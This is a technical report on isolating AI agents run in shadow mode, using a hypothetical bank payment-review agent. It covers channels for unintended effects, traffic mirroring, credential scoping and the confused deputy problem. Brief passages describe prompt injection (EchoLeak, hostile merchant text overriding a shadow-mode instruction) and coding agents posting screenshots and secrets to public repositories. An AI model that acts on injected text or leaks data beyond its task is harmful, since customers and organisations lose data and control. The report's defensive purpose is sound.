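# Keeping AI systems in shadow mode from acting on the world

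## What shadow mode is and what it is used for

Shadow mode means running a new system on live inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. People or an older system (the live system) still make the actual decisions. Software companies and hospitals use shadow mode to watch a replacement under real conditions before anyone depends on it. It is safe only if the new system has no outside effect, meaning it changes nothing beyond its own storage. This rules out payments, messages, writes to a shared database, and any change to a human decision.

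Shadow mode goes by many names. A practitioner's guide, *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019), equates it with Google's "dark launch", while *Shadow Testing*, a page in Microsoft's engineering playbook, calls the two similar but separate. Hospitals use the terms silent trial, silent deployment and silent running. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI after deployment, Tikhomirov and colleagues surveyed the silent-trial literature in 2026 and found that terms and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance.

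Sources differ in what they allow a system in shadow mode to do, as well as in what they call it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* uses a strict definition, under which the system's outputs neither enter the medical record nor influence clinical decisions. At Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, a model scores each day's cardiology outpatients for their risk of unplanned admission or death. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes the model as "silent-running", yet the pipeline places its scores in the hospital's electronic health record, where researchers can read them. Nobody is supposed to use the scores for care, but writing to a live record is still an outside effect, and the orthopaedic guide's definition would rule it out. Some software documentation also uses "shadow" for a system that performs its writes against a non-production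 target, such as a copy of the database. Because these writes are real, a single wrong address could send them to the production system.

### How it differs from other kinds of testing

| Arrangement | Inputs | What becomes of the new system's output |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored data | Past cases | Goes to a file, for comparison with past decisions |
| Staging environment | Test data in a copy of the production setup | Takes effect inside the copy |
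| Dry run | Whatever the operator supplies | The program lists its steps without performing them |
| Shadow mode | Live cases as they arrive | Goes to a log, while the live system decides |
| Canary release | A small share of live cases | Takes effect for that share |
| A/B test | Live cases, split at random | Takes effect for one of the groups |

Replay, which runs stored cases through a system, is the method most similar to shadow mode. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), the developers stored every decision that their production agent made, then ran 549 stored batches back through the same pipeline to train and test a smaller language model. Replay takes few resources and can be repeated. But because stored cases are already complete and in a known format, replay is a poor test of how a system handles a data feed that arrives late or changes overnight.

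A staging environment is a separate copy of the production setup. According to the 2019 guide, such copies drift from the original because realistic test data is hard to make when the real data is sensitive, the copy goes stale, and few companies will pay for as many machines in staging as in production. A dry run is usually a switch inside the program, and it is safe only if every branch of the code obeys that switch. The guide also distinguishes shadow mode from a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of software on or off. A flag may start or stop a shadow run, but it does not provide a side-by-side comparison.

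Canary releases and A/B tests differ from shadow mode because they expose real customers to the new system's mistakes. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls shadow mode passive and A/B testing active, and gives a usual order of stages: offline tests, simulator, replay, shadow, canary, full deployment. The active stages carry more risk, but they show the consequences of the system's actions. If a system in shadow mode would have phoned a customer, for example, the test can't show what the customer would have said.

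### A payment-review agent

A hypothetical bank has a fraud system that combines fixed rules with a statistical score. The system approves, declines or holds each card payment, and human analysts review the held ones. The bank wants to know whether an AI agent would review payments better. An agent here means a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next and calls software tools to do it.

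The payment-review agent receives a copy of the data for every incoming payment: the amount, merchant, country and device, the card's recent history, any notes on file, and anything the customer has written to the bank. Three of its tools act on the world, by blocking a card, emailing a customer or writing to a case file. In shadow mode, the existing fraud system still decides every payment, and the agent's decisions, such as "block this card and email the holder", are logged but not carried out.

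If the bank isolates the agent badly, the agent could stop a traveller's card from working at a hotel desk, even though it was only meant to watch. It could also email a customer about an investigation that does not exist. Less obviously, an analyst may mistake the agent's note in a case file for a colleague's and base a decision on it. The 2019 guide already warned that when a company copies ordinary software's traffic to a second system, the two systems must not both collect payments or send emails. The risk is larger with an agent. The bank can simply discard a fraud score, but an agent does much of its work through tool calls before it gives a final answer, and discarding that answer does not undo them.

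### What shadow phases have caught

The usual reason for running a system in shadow mode is that live data differs from test data in ways nobody thought to test. A period in shadow mode can check whether inputs are available on time, how many alerts the system would raise, and whether its probabilities are calibrated (whether cases it rates at 20% turn out positive about 20% of the time), as *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* describes for reproductive medicine. With language models, a single evaluation also soon goes out of date, because providers release new model versions, organisations adjust their prompts and document collections change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes this point and recommends shadow deployment for high-risk uses.

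The best-documented example is a model built at a Toronto children's hospital to read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, who reported on it in *The silent trial* (2022), trained it on images of 1,643 kidneys, holding back a random fifth for testing, on which it reached an AUC of 0.90. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

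From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients without showing its predictions to the treating clinicians. Across 523 kidneys, the AUC was 0.50. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney, including all 387 that did not go on to surgery. Its sensitivity (the share of obstructed kidneys flagged) was therefore 100%, and its specificity (the share of unobstructed kidneys cleared) was 0%.

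Kwong and colleagues suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training set and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely changed the AUC, which was then 0.51. The main cause was a difference in file format. The training images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUC rose to 0.85. More testing on the original archive would not have revealed this problem, because the archive held only the old format.

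The team measured that 0.85 on the same kidneys it had used to look for the fault, so it somewhat overstates how well the fix worked. A second silent trial on 711 new kidneys gives better evidence. In that trial, a version retrained on both earlier sets reached an AUC of 0.91, but its specificity was 54%, below the 69% of the original test. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon and the family.

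A more recent deployment had a smaller drop in performance, and its team was less concerned about it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that sorts children's heart admissions into short stays of one to three days and longer ones. Its accuracy on 302 test patients was 0.88. The hospital then ran it silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024, storing the predictions where clinicians could not see them, and its accuracy fell to 0.776 (0.766 in the paper's discussion section).

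Rigny and colleagues call this consistent with the test results, which seems generous. The error rate rose from 12% to about 22%, and a rule that guessed "long stay" for every child in the test set would have scored 0.73 on that set. They note that short stays are harder to predict. The inputs may also be a cause, though this is speculation. The team built the training data on the assumption that diagnosis codes were already on file on the first day, and such an assumption can fail when a model has only what is in the record at admission.

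Outside medicine, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a live system in which shadow mode exposed a fault on the first day. Wu, an independent researcher, built an automated checker that reads the daily output of a language-model agent system and looks for internal errors that appear as plausible content. In offline tests, it caught all six known bad examples and wrongly flagged none of four good ones. On its first production run, in shadow mode, it misfired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, and it would have done so every day. Wu fixed the rule that same day, and the next 26 days ran clean. The offline result was weak evidence that false alarms would be rare, because zero in four tries is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about one in two. This is one person's account of his own system, but the incident is concrete and easy to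 believe.

Only one study covered here measures the shadow stage's share of detections, and it is a simulation. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) planted faults in upgrades to a simulated robot arm and passed the upgrades through a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then a shadow stage. The sandbox accounted for 60% of the detections and the shadow stage for the other 40%. Unstable retrying, for instance, appeared only under the timing of the shadow stage. Qin and colleagues also estimate from recorded traces that unsafe activations would rise from 0% to 6.2% without the shadow stage, and a partial re-run agreed to within two percentage points. The results support the idea that the two stages catch different things. However, the team chose the faults and the "live" inputs came from a simulator, so the 40% applies only to this test bed and doesn't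 predict the rate a bank would see.

### Whether the system can act, and what its records are worth

The rest of this report examines whether the shadow system can act on the world and whether its records show how it would perform if it were in charge.

A new version that works on replicated traffic can still send emails, though Microsoft's page defines shadow mode as having zero impact on production because the traffic is replicated. Even when nothing goes wrong, shadowing all traffic can require double the capacity at peak times, according to the 2019 guide. A clean record can also mean very little. After Wu switched his checker from shadow to enforcing mode, it raised no alarms in twelve observed days, and he reports its live precision as undefined because there were no alarms to assess. The bank may also never learn whether a payment declined by its existing fraud system was honest.

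There are three ways a shadow system can act when it should not, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

**A configuration error** can let an action through even when the agent does what its designers expected. Wu kept a log of such mistakes in his own checker. Preview runs, which should have left no trace, saved scores to the production record. The checker's test suite wrote made-up failures into the production history about three times a day for roughly two months. The launcher also didn't load the file containing the setting that was supposed to take the checker out of shadow mode. This was harmless only because the program defaulted to shadow mode. If it had defaulted to acting, an untested system would have acted while its operator believed it was only watching.

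**The model itself may start an action.** This can happen even when the setup works exactly as built, if the model uses a route that nobody had thought of as an action or uses a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. Hostile text is one trigger. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. In shadow mode, the payment-review agent still reads text from strangers in merchants' descriptions and customers' messages, so it gets the same hostile text as the live system, at the same time.

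An agent in shadow mode can affect the world without a working tool if a person acts on its output. Wu's shadow verdicts changed no scores and set off no alarms, but they appeared in a labelled section of a daily report, where a human could read them. Suppose a bank analyst sees in a similar report that the agent would have blocked a card, and she blocks it. She has every right to do so, and no permission setting on the agent will stop her. The customer loses the card, and the bank can no longer fairly compare the agent's decision with the analyst's, because the agent influenced hers.

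## Tracing every route from a live input to an outside effect

Before anyone switches on the payment-review agent, the bank needs a list of the agent's execution channels. An execution channel is a route by which a system's output or activity can cause an outside effect. Activity counts because a system can change things without deciding anything. For example, it can mark a message as read or use up database connections that other programs need.

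The agent's three action tools are the obvious routes to an outside effect. An engineer who lists only these tools will miss most of the other routes, because many run through the systems that deliver the agent's inputs and collect its logs.

### Drawing up the inventory

A practical way to find the channels is to pick one live input and follow it from arrival to deletion:

1. Write down where the input comes from and what copies it.
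2. List every component that touches the copy, including queues, caches, log collectors and backups.
3. For each component, ask what it can change. The answer depends on its permissions, whatever its designers intended. A program that only ever reads a table but could write to it goes down as able to write.
4. For each component, ask who or what reads its output. Add every reader to the list, and ask the same two questions about it.
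5. End a branch only where the data disappears for good, or where it stays in the shadow system's own storage and nothing else reads it.
6. Repeat the exercise for inputs that go wrong, such as one that arrives twice, times out or crashes the agent.

Suppose a customer pays €40 at a petrol station. A small program turns a copy from the bank's payment stream into text, and the agent sends that text to a language model, which may run on another company's machines. The model calls a tool that queries a database for the card's history, then proposes blocking the card, and the proposal goes into a log. Step 4 is to find out what reads that log. A nightly job might copy all logs into the bank's data warehouse, where one program counts blocked cards for a management report and another gathers examples for training the next fraud model. Neither program belongs to the agent project, and both would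 treat the proposed block as a real one.

Step 6 is there because error handling often repeats work. A programmer's account of one such fault, *sending massive emails considered harmful* (2017), describes a web application that sent emails from background jobs, using a library that automatically reran any job that failed. Rerunning a job is safe only if the job is idempotent, meaning that a second run has no further effect, and the email job was not. Preview runs and automated tests need the same treatment as errors because they wrote to the production record in Wu's checker.

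Even careful engineers will list only the routes they can think of, and a language model may find another. The bank therefore also needs a default-deny rule, which blocks everything not expressly permitted. The inventory then shows which exceptions the agent needs.

### Ways of copying live inputs

The inventory starts with the copying mechanism, which can cause outside effects of its own.

**Proxy mirroring.** A proxy is a program that passes requests from callers to a service. Mirroring means sending a copy of each live request to a second system and discarding the second system's reply. Envoy's *HTTP route components (proto)* describes mirroring in Envoy, an open-source proxy, as "fire and forget", meaning that Envoy returns the live service's reply without waiting for the shadow service. Envoy also adds "-shadow" to the host name in the copied request so that engineers can tell the two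 requests apart in logs, unless an operator turns this off.

If the operator sets no percentage, Envoy copies every request. Istio's *Mirroring* describes the same default for Istio, which manages Envoy proxies across many services. An engineer who meant to copy 1% of traffic but left out the line that sets the percentage would copy all of it. Envoy can also choose where to send the copy by reading a header, one of the labelled lines sent with a web request. Unless the bank removes that header from incoming traffic, an outside caller could in principle influence where copies go.

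The effect of mirroring also depends on where the proxy sits. agentgateway's *Mirroring* describes the same feature in a gateway for traffic to language models and their tools. If an operator mirrors requests to a model, a second model gets a copy of the question, but mirroring requests to a tool sends a second tool a copy of the command, so "block this card" may run twice.

**Managed shadow tests.** Cloud providers sell mirroring as a service. In Amazon SageMaker, which hosts machine-learning models, the operator picks a production model and a shadow model. According to AWS's *Shadow tests*, the service copies requests to the shadow model within the same endpoint (the address that receives requests) and returns only the production model's replies. A test can last from one hour to 30 days, and runs for seven days by default. AWS discards the shadow model's replies unless the operator chooses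 to capture them, and without them the operator has figures for speed and errors but no decisions to review.

The managed service handles the copying and the replies, but the operator still decides what the shadow model is allowed to access. The sample code in AWS's *Testing models with shadow variants* gives both models the same execution role, the identity that sets their permissions in Amazon's cloud, so a shadow model set up this way has the same access as the live one. The service doesn't support some setups, including serverless endpoints and endpoints that host several models.

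Together AI's *shadow experiments* describes a similar arrangement for its model endpoints. When the shadow system is only a hosted language model, discarding its reply protects against outside effects. The model requests a tool call by writing it in the reply, and the tool runs only if a program outside the model acts on that text. This makes the test less realistic, because the shadow model never receives the tool's result and cannot take its own second step. The next copied request contains the conversation as the live model continued it. The operator can therefore compare the two models one step at a time, but cannot see what outcome the shadow model would have reached on its own. The payment-review agent is different because its own program runs the tools.

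A shadow agent can receive live inputs through a separate subscription to an event stream. Many companies publish each business event to such a stream, which any number of programs can read. In Apache Kafka, a widely used system of this kind, readers belong to named groups. Each group gets every event, and its members divide the events among themselves. If the agent subscribes under its own group name, it receives all payments and the live system loses none. If an engineer copies the live system's configuration, including the group name, Kafka assigns the agent a share of the live system's work. Some payments would then reach only the agent, whose decisions nobody carries out.

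Another advantage of an event stream over mirroring is that an event only records that someone requested a payment, so nothing happens unless a program has been written to act on it. A mirrored payment request is an instruction, and a service that receives it may carry it out.

A database replica is a second copy of a database that follows changes in the first, called the primary. Replicas are commonly read-only, so an agent that reads from one cannot alter the live data through it. The agent may see slightly old data because changes take time to reach the replica.

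A replica can still harm the primary through load. *Billing Incident Post-Mortem* (2013) describes such a failure at Twilio, which sells telephone and messaging services to software developers. At 1:35 one morning, all the replicas of Twilio's billing database lost contact with the primary. They reconnected at the same time, and each requested a complete copy of the data. By 2:39, the load was causing services that relied on the primary to fail, and engineers restarted the primary at 2:42. At 3:28, Twilio's monitoring detected a billing fault that had wrongly charged customers' credit cards and suspended some accounts. These replicas had no shadow system attached, but a bank that adds a replica for its shadow agent adds another machine that can load the primary in the same way. The bank should know how the primary performs when all its replicas reconnect at once.

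### What discarding the reply leaves in place

Suppose a customer asks a bank to email a statement, and a proxy mirrors the request to a shadow service. The live service emails the statement. The shadow service also looks up the account, puts an email in the outgoing queue and replies that it has finished. The proxy discards that reply, but the email goes out over a separate connection that bypasses the proxy, so the customer gets two statements.

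The demonstrations that accompany the proxies show the mirrored service handling the request in full. In Istio's example, both services log the same request in the same second, and the second logs a successful 361-byte reply. The logs in Envoy's *Route mirroring policies* also show the mirrored service completing its copy of the request. In both cases, the service has finished its work before the proxy discards the reply. *grey and dark releases and a b testing* lists emails, charges, reduced stock counts and queued messages among the effects that reach real users even though the shadow service sends them no reply.

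Vendors' safety claims for mirroring are therefore too broad. *Traffic Mirroring*, the guide to the Traefik proxy, describes the method as free of "any risk to users". Emissary-ingress' *Traffic shadowing* claims "zero production impact" and, like Microsoft, gives as the reason that the traffic is copied. These claims hold for a service that only computes an answer, but not for one that writes data, sends messages or charges customers. The Emissary-ingress page itself suggests that the shadow service store its data in a test database, which would be unnecessary if copying traffic made writes harmless.

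Traefik also notes that a mirror's failures do not appear in a company's metrics for customer requests, because customers never receive the mirror's replies. An operator who watches only those metrics could miss that a shadow service was failing or sending emails. The mirror also receives a full copy of each request, including any login token the customer's app attached.

### Reads that change something

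Some reads change the data they read, though engineers often treat read access as harmless. In IMAP, a standard protocol for reading email from a server, requesting a message's body marks the message as read unless the request uses the "peek" form. Suppose a customer writes to the fraud team's shared inbox to say that a payment was genuine. If the agent opens the message with an ordinary request, an analyst who works through the unread messages may never get to it, and the customer may not get an answer.

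An agent in shadow mode can disrupt live work just by reading from a work queue. A stream such as Kafka keeps an event after a program has read it, but a typical work queue hands each message to one reader and deletes it once that reader confirms it. If the agent takes held payments from the analysts' queue, the analysts don't get them. Even if the agent never confirms a message, many queues hide it from other readers for a set time, which delays the payment. Only the live system should read from that queue, and the component that fills it should also put a copy of each message in a second queue for the agent.

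Database reads can also affect the live system. A program that is about to update some rows may read them with a query that locks them, so that nothing else can change them first. If the agent's code reuses such a query from the live system, the lock can delay a real payment while the language model generates its answer.

Reads that leave the bank are harder to undo. When the agent opens a link in a customer's message, the website's owner learns that someone opened it, and some links confirm or cancel a request as soon as a program fetches them. Outside services may also charge for each lookup. Velobot Wiki's *Shadow Traffic and Dark Launches* (2026) mentions fraud-data vendors that bill this way. The page is anonymous and documents no incidents, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often these things happen.

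### Interference through shared resources

A shadow system that sends nothing and writes to no customer record can still disturb the live system if the two share resources. Cortex's *Requests mirroring to secondary cluster*, which covers a system for storing monitoring data, states that the second cluster's performance and availability do not affect requests to the first. That is reasonable if the two clusters share nothing behind the proxy. Cane (2026), an engineer who recommends mirroring, has found the extra load on the proxy negligible but advises others to measure it. He considers running two production systems in parallel the real cost.

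Outside services usually limit how many requests a customer may send. Suppose an address-checking service allows the bank 100 lookups a second, and the live fraud system makes 60 at its busiest. If the agent receives every payment and makes one lookup for each, the total reaches 120, and the service refuses one request in six. If the refusals are spread evenly, the live system loses 10 of its 60 checks each second. Copying only half the payments to the agent brings the total down to 90, which is within the limit. But the agent's use should be capped with a separate quota, because it may make three lookups for one payment and none for the next, whatever percentage of traffic is copied.

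A shadow system can delay the live one by using up a connection pool they share, which is a fixed set of open database connections that programs borrow and return. The average number in use equals the rate at which programs borrow connections multiplied by how long they keep them. A fraud rule that keeps a connection for a hundredth of a second hardly affects a pool of 50. An agent that keeps one for ten seconds while its language model responds will occupy all 50 at only five payments a second, and the live system then has to wait for a connection.

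A cache keeps recent results ready for reuse. If the agent shares the live system's cache, it can push out entries that the live system needs or store results in a form that the live system can't use. Giving the agent its own cache prevents this. But if the bank copies only 5% of payments to the agent, that cache stays mostly empty, and the agent looks slower and more resource-intensive than it would at full volume. Velobot Wiki warns against using such figures to forecast production cost.

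A feature store carries a greater risk. It is a database of prepared model inputs, such as the number of payments a card has made in the past hour, and several systems may both read and update it. Suppose the live system declines a card after more than five payments in an hour, and a customer makes three. If the agent's input program also updates the counter, the store shows six and the live system declines an honest payment, even though the agent has made no decision and its log contains nothing unusual.

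Analytics and training data are slower channels. In the petrol-station example, the management report counted a proposed block as an actual one. Staff might notice a sudden doubling in reported blocks and correct the report. They are less likely to notice proposed blocks in the training data for the next fraud model. If the training job labels each one as confirmed fraud, the new model learns the agent's mistakes, and the resulting harm appears months later in a different system's decisions.

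Velobot Wiki recommends marking every shadow request so that later systems can ignore, divert or refuse it. The marker helps with reports, but it protects only where the receiving program checks for it, and the bank would have to confirm that every program does. Storage that the analytics and training jobs have no permission to read works whether or not those jobs check for the marker.

People can also be one of these channels. *Shadow mode deployments*, by an engineer who ran text classifiers in shadow mode for an automated customer-support system, describes how the company turned a sample of the classifiers' decisions into review tasks for staff. Within days, the team knew what share of the flagged conversations had been flagged correctly, and what share of the conversations that should have been flagged the classifiers had found. The bank would want the same figures, but to keep the shadow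 output from influencing live decisions, it should give the tasks to reviewers who are not handling the same payments, or release them only after the live decision is final.

### The inventory for the payment-review agent

The table lists the agent's channels. Several rows include an interception point, the component that receives a proposed action and records it instead of carrying it out. Egress is network traffic leaving the environment where a system runs.

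| Channel | Worst effect | Reversible? | Control that should close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-blocking tool | A traveller's card stops working | Partly: the bank can unblock the card, but the missed purchase is gone | No permission to block cards; interception point |
| Email tool | A customer reads about an investigation that doesn't exist, or receives another customer's details | No | No permission to send mail; interception point |
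| Case-file tool | An analyst takes the agent's note for a colleague's and acts on it | The note is, but the decision may not be | Read-only access; interception point |
| Mirrored payment request | A second service charges the customer again | Partly, by refund | Copy payment events instead of requests |
| Event stream or analysts' queue | Payments reach the agent and never reach the live system | Partly: the bank can resend them, but late | Separate subscription; no access to the live queue |
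| Shared inbox | A customer's message looks read, and nobody answers | Yes, if someone notices in time | Separate copy of incoming messages |
| Feature store | The live system counts payments twice and declines honest ones | The counter is, but the declined payments are not | Read-only copy of the store |
| Lookup quotas, connection pools and caches | Live fraud checks fail at the busiest hour | No, for the payments affected | Separate quota, pool and cache; a switch that stops copying at once |
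| Web links and lookups | Customer data leaves the bank, or a link confirms a request | No | Default deny on egress |
| Language-model provider | Customer data stays on another company's machines | No | Permit only the approved provider; remove details the agent doesn't need |
| Logs read by analytics | Reports count proposed blocks as real | Yes, by correcting the reports | Separate storage that analytics cannot read |
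| Logs read by training jobs | The next fraud model learns from the agent's errors | Partly, by retraining | Separate storage that training jobs cannot read |
| Dashboards and review tasks | An analyst blocks a card because the agent would have | Partly, as with the blocking tool | Show outputs only after the live decision is final |

The first three rows have two controls each because either could fail. For example, if an engineer mistakenly points the blocking tool at the real card system, the call bypasses the interception point, but the missing permission still stops it. None of the controls is an instruction to the agent, because a prompt saying "you are in shadow mode, do not block cards" would leave the channel open, and hostile text in a merchant's description could override it.

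Which routes to close first depends on whether their effects are reversible and how soon anyone would notice them. A blocked customer phones the bank within minutes. A doubled counter produces scattered complaints about declined payments, which look like the live fraud system's ordinary errors. Changes to training data produce none. The bank should close the blocking and email tools first because of the harm a single call can do. The feature store and training jobs are nearly as urgent, since their effects build up while the shadow run appears to be going well.

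### How much realism to give up

Each control makes the shadow run safer but less like production. A common compromise is to copy only requests that read data. Web requests carry a method that signals their purpose. GET usually asks for information, while POST, PUT and DELETE usually change something. Diffy, a tool Twitter built to compare an old version of a service with a new one, ignores POST, PUT and DELETE requests "for safety reasons" unless the operator adds a setting. In a note in the code, Twitter warns that side effects can be dangerous if replayed on production systems. The precaution makes sense because the tool's example command lists three running copies of the service, and a charge sent to all of them could go through three times.

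LinkedIn did something similar with its news feed. Barot (2017), then an engineer there, described a "dark canary", a production server that receives a copy of live read-only requests and never answers users. Barot reports that the feed's read requests vary enough to trigger large classes of unforeseen errors, so reads alone are a demanding test. The engineers could also multiply the copied traffic to see how much load a server could handle. This approach suits a feed because much of its work is fetching things for people to look at.

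Copying only read requests leaves the write path untested, so it cannot show whether the new version stores a record correctly, rejects an invalid one, or copes when two people change the same record at once. The HTTP method is also an imperfect guide to what a request does. A badly designed GET can change data, and some protocols use POST even for reads. Mercurial, a tool for tracking versions of source code, required POST for every request in the second version of its web protocol, so a filter that copied only GET requests would have discarded all of that traffic.

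Payments pose the same difficulty. Every payment request is a request to change something, so if the bank copied only read requests, the agent would see no payments. The bank can instead copy payment events, which give the agent the full live data without an instruction to pay anyone.

The agent's own writes need a separate decision. Emissary-ingress suggests using a test database, which lets the writes happen and so tests them properly. However, the test data drifts away from the live data as the two systems make different decisions, and the database doesn't stop emails or calls to outside companies. Another option, from Velobot Wiki, is to run all the logic and stop just before the write. This avoids the second database but leaves the final step untested. An agent that calls tools would also need a substitute for each tool's real response, usually from a stub, which returns a response without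 changing anything.

The bank's agent should receive live, complete events. Card history can come from a replica, but a thief testing a stolen card may make several small payments within seconds, and a replica that lags by five seconds would hide the earlier ones when the agent most needs them. The bank should record the lag with each decision so that it doesn't blame the agent for data it never had. The three action tools should stay closed throughout, so the shadow run can't test whether the case-file system would accept the agent's notes or whether the card system would reject a badly formed request to block a card. The bank can check both in a staging environment with invented customers.

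## Giving the shadow system credentials that cannot act

The payment-review agent can't block a card if the card system rejects its requests. Whether it does depends on which account the agent runs under and what the bank allows that account to do. Authentication identifies the account making a request, usually from a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that the system accepts as proof of identity). Authorisation determines whether that account may do what was requested. In shadow mode, the agent should pass authentication wherever it needs data and fail authorisation whenever it tries to change something.

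Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege by giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The agent's task in shadow mode is to read about payments and propose decisions, so it needs no permission to write to any live system.

### Setting up the account

The bank starts by giving the agent its own service identity, the account that a program runs under and that carries its permissions. Reusing the live fraud system's account, as AWS's sample code does, would be quicker, but the agent would then have all of that system's powers, and the bank's audit logs couldn't show which of the two blocked a card.

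Letting the shadow system use an employee's account is no better. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that some coding agents, when developers asked them to prove that a fix worked, posted screenshots to public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a service that stores source code. Researchers at Glow Labs found images from over 300 organisations, and 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' own usernames. At one manufacturer, the agent ran on a developer's laptop and used the developer's personal account, so the security team never saw the leak. Glow Labs counted only leaks, so its figures don't show how often agents do this.

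Next, the bank grants read access only to named tables or, if possible, named columns. Access to a whole database would also cover any table added later.

The bank then adds an explicit denial of writes, even though the account has no write permission, because accounts gain permissions over time. An administrator might add the agent's account to a group to fix a reporting problem, without noticing that the group can edit case files. In Amazon's cloud, an explicit denial overrides any grant, including later ones. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and the standard permission system in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, have no such rule and only add permissions together. For a database, a read-only replica gives the same protection. A team outside the agent project should control the denial, because anyone who can edit it can also delete it.

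Credentials should expire within minutes, so that a copy left in a log or a backup soon becomes useless. Expiry does little against someone who can request a new credential. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes an attack tool that takes a stolen token, finds every repository the token can open and plants an automated job in each. The job prints the repository's secrets into a log for the attacker to download. Cloud records also show planted jobs taking on the victims' roles in Amazon's cloud. The bank therefore has to restrict which program may request the agent's credential, as well as how long it lasts.

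Finally, the system that would carry out an action has to enforce the limit itself. A "read-only" switch in the agent's own program stops working if the program has a bug or someone overwrites the setting. Even a switch in the database may not be enough. PostgreSQL lets an administrator make an account's sessions read-only by default, but a session can turn that off with one command. Even then, the database rejects writes to any table the account doesn't have permission to change.

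### How a shadow system picks up extra powers

Careful permissions on the agent's account protect nothing if the agent can also get someone else's credentials. This often happens by accident.

An engineer who sets up the shadow system may copy the live system's configuration file, including its database password. *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, a Cybernews article, shows how easily secrets end up in such files. When a developer gives the coding agent Claude Code standing approval for a command, it saves the exact command, including any password, to a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found public copies of this file in 103,617 repositories, and 1,994 of them, about 2%, exposed sensitive secrets. The bank should write the agent's configuration from scratch and keep credentials out of it. The file can instead name a secrets manager, a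 service that gives each program only the credentials for its own account, so that a copied file exposes no credentials.

Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. By default, a program also passes its environment variables to every program it launches, so an agent started from the live system's launcher may receive the live system's keys. The launcher should start the agent with no environment variables except those on a short list.

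The machine running the agent may also have a role with its own permissions. Cloud providers often let any program on a virtual machine request temporary credentials for that role from a fixed local address, and many cloud software libraries do so automatically if they find no other credentials. If an engineer deletes the agent's key to make the agent safer, the library may use the machine's role instead, which could have more permissions than the key did. The bank should run the agent on a machine with no role, block access to the local address, and make the program stop if its own credential is missing.

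Group membership gives an account permissions that don't appear in its own settings. An account in "fraud systems" has all of that group's permissions, and may also have those of a larger group that "fraud systems" belongs to. Some systems also put every account into a built-in group. The agent's account should join no optional groups, the bank should check what the built-in ones allow, and the explicit denial should block the permissions of any group that someone adds later.

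Documents can contain secrets as well. A colleague may have pasted a password into a case note, which the agent will then read. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that even a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had kept a public repository that exposed credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts. The bank can scan documents before the agent reads them and replace any password it finds. But scanners look for known key formats, as the Cybernews article explains, and often miss a password typed as an ordinary word in a command. Live systems should therefore also refuse logins from the agent's machine under any account except the agent's own.

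Copied web requests carry the customer's credentials. After a customer logs in to her bank's app, the app attaches a session cookie or a bearer token to each request so she doesn't have to log in again. A bearer token works for whoever holds it. If a proxy copies the whole request, the shadow system can use her token to move money or change her address. Limits on the shadow system's own account don't apply, because the request arrives under the customer's name, and the audit log records it as hers.

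A shadow system can also harm the customer by using a copied token for its normal purpose. Some apps hold a refresh token, which they exchange for a new bearer token when the old one expires. Many login services accept each refresh token only once and treat a second use as a sign of theft. If the shadow system uses a copied refresh token before the customer's app does, the app's attempt is the second use, and the service may log her out.

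The proxy should remove these credentials before it sends the copy. Deleting the cookie and authorisation headers removes most of them, but some applications also put tokens in web addresses or in the body of a request. Copying only a list of permitted fields is safer because it leaves out unexpected tokens. If the shadow service won't run without a logged-in customer, the proxy can attach a signed statement of the customer's identity, in a form that no live service accepts.

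### The confused deputy

An agent without write permission or stolen credentials can still cause a write by asking another program to do it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the problem with a nearly true story from about 1977. Hardy's employer, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers. One of its programs was a compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records.

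Users could name a file for the compiler to fill with debugging output. One user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not. Security engineers now call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to act for them like this.

Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to indicate which one it was using. A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and the directory held other sensitive ones. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it.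 The user would have given the compiler a capability for his output file, but he couldn't have given it one for the billing file because he didn't have one.

The payment-review agent could write to a case file through a helper service in the same way. Suppose the bank has a service that summarises a customer's recent history. Analysts like to keep these summaries, so the service has an option to save them to the case file and permission to write there. The agent requests a summary with that option switched on, perhaps because an engineer copied the request from the live system. The case-file system accepts the write because the summary service has permission. The denial on the agent's account doesn't block the write, because it comes from the summary service's account.

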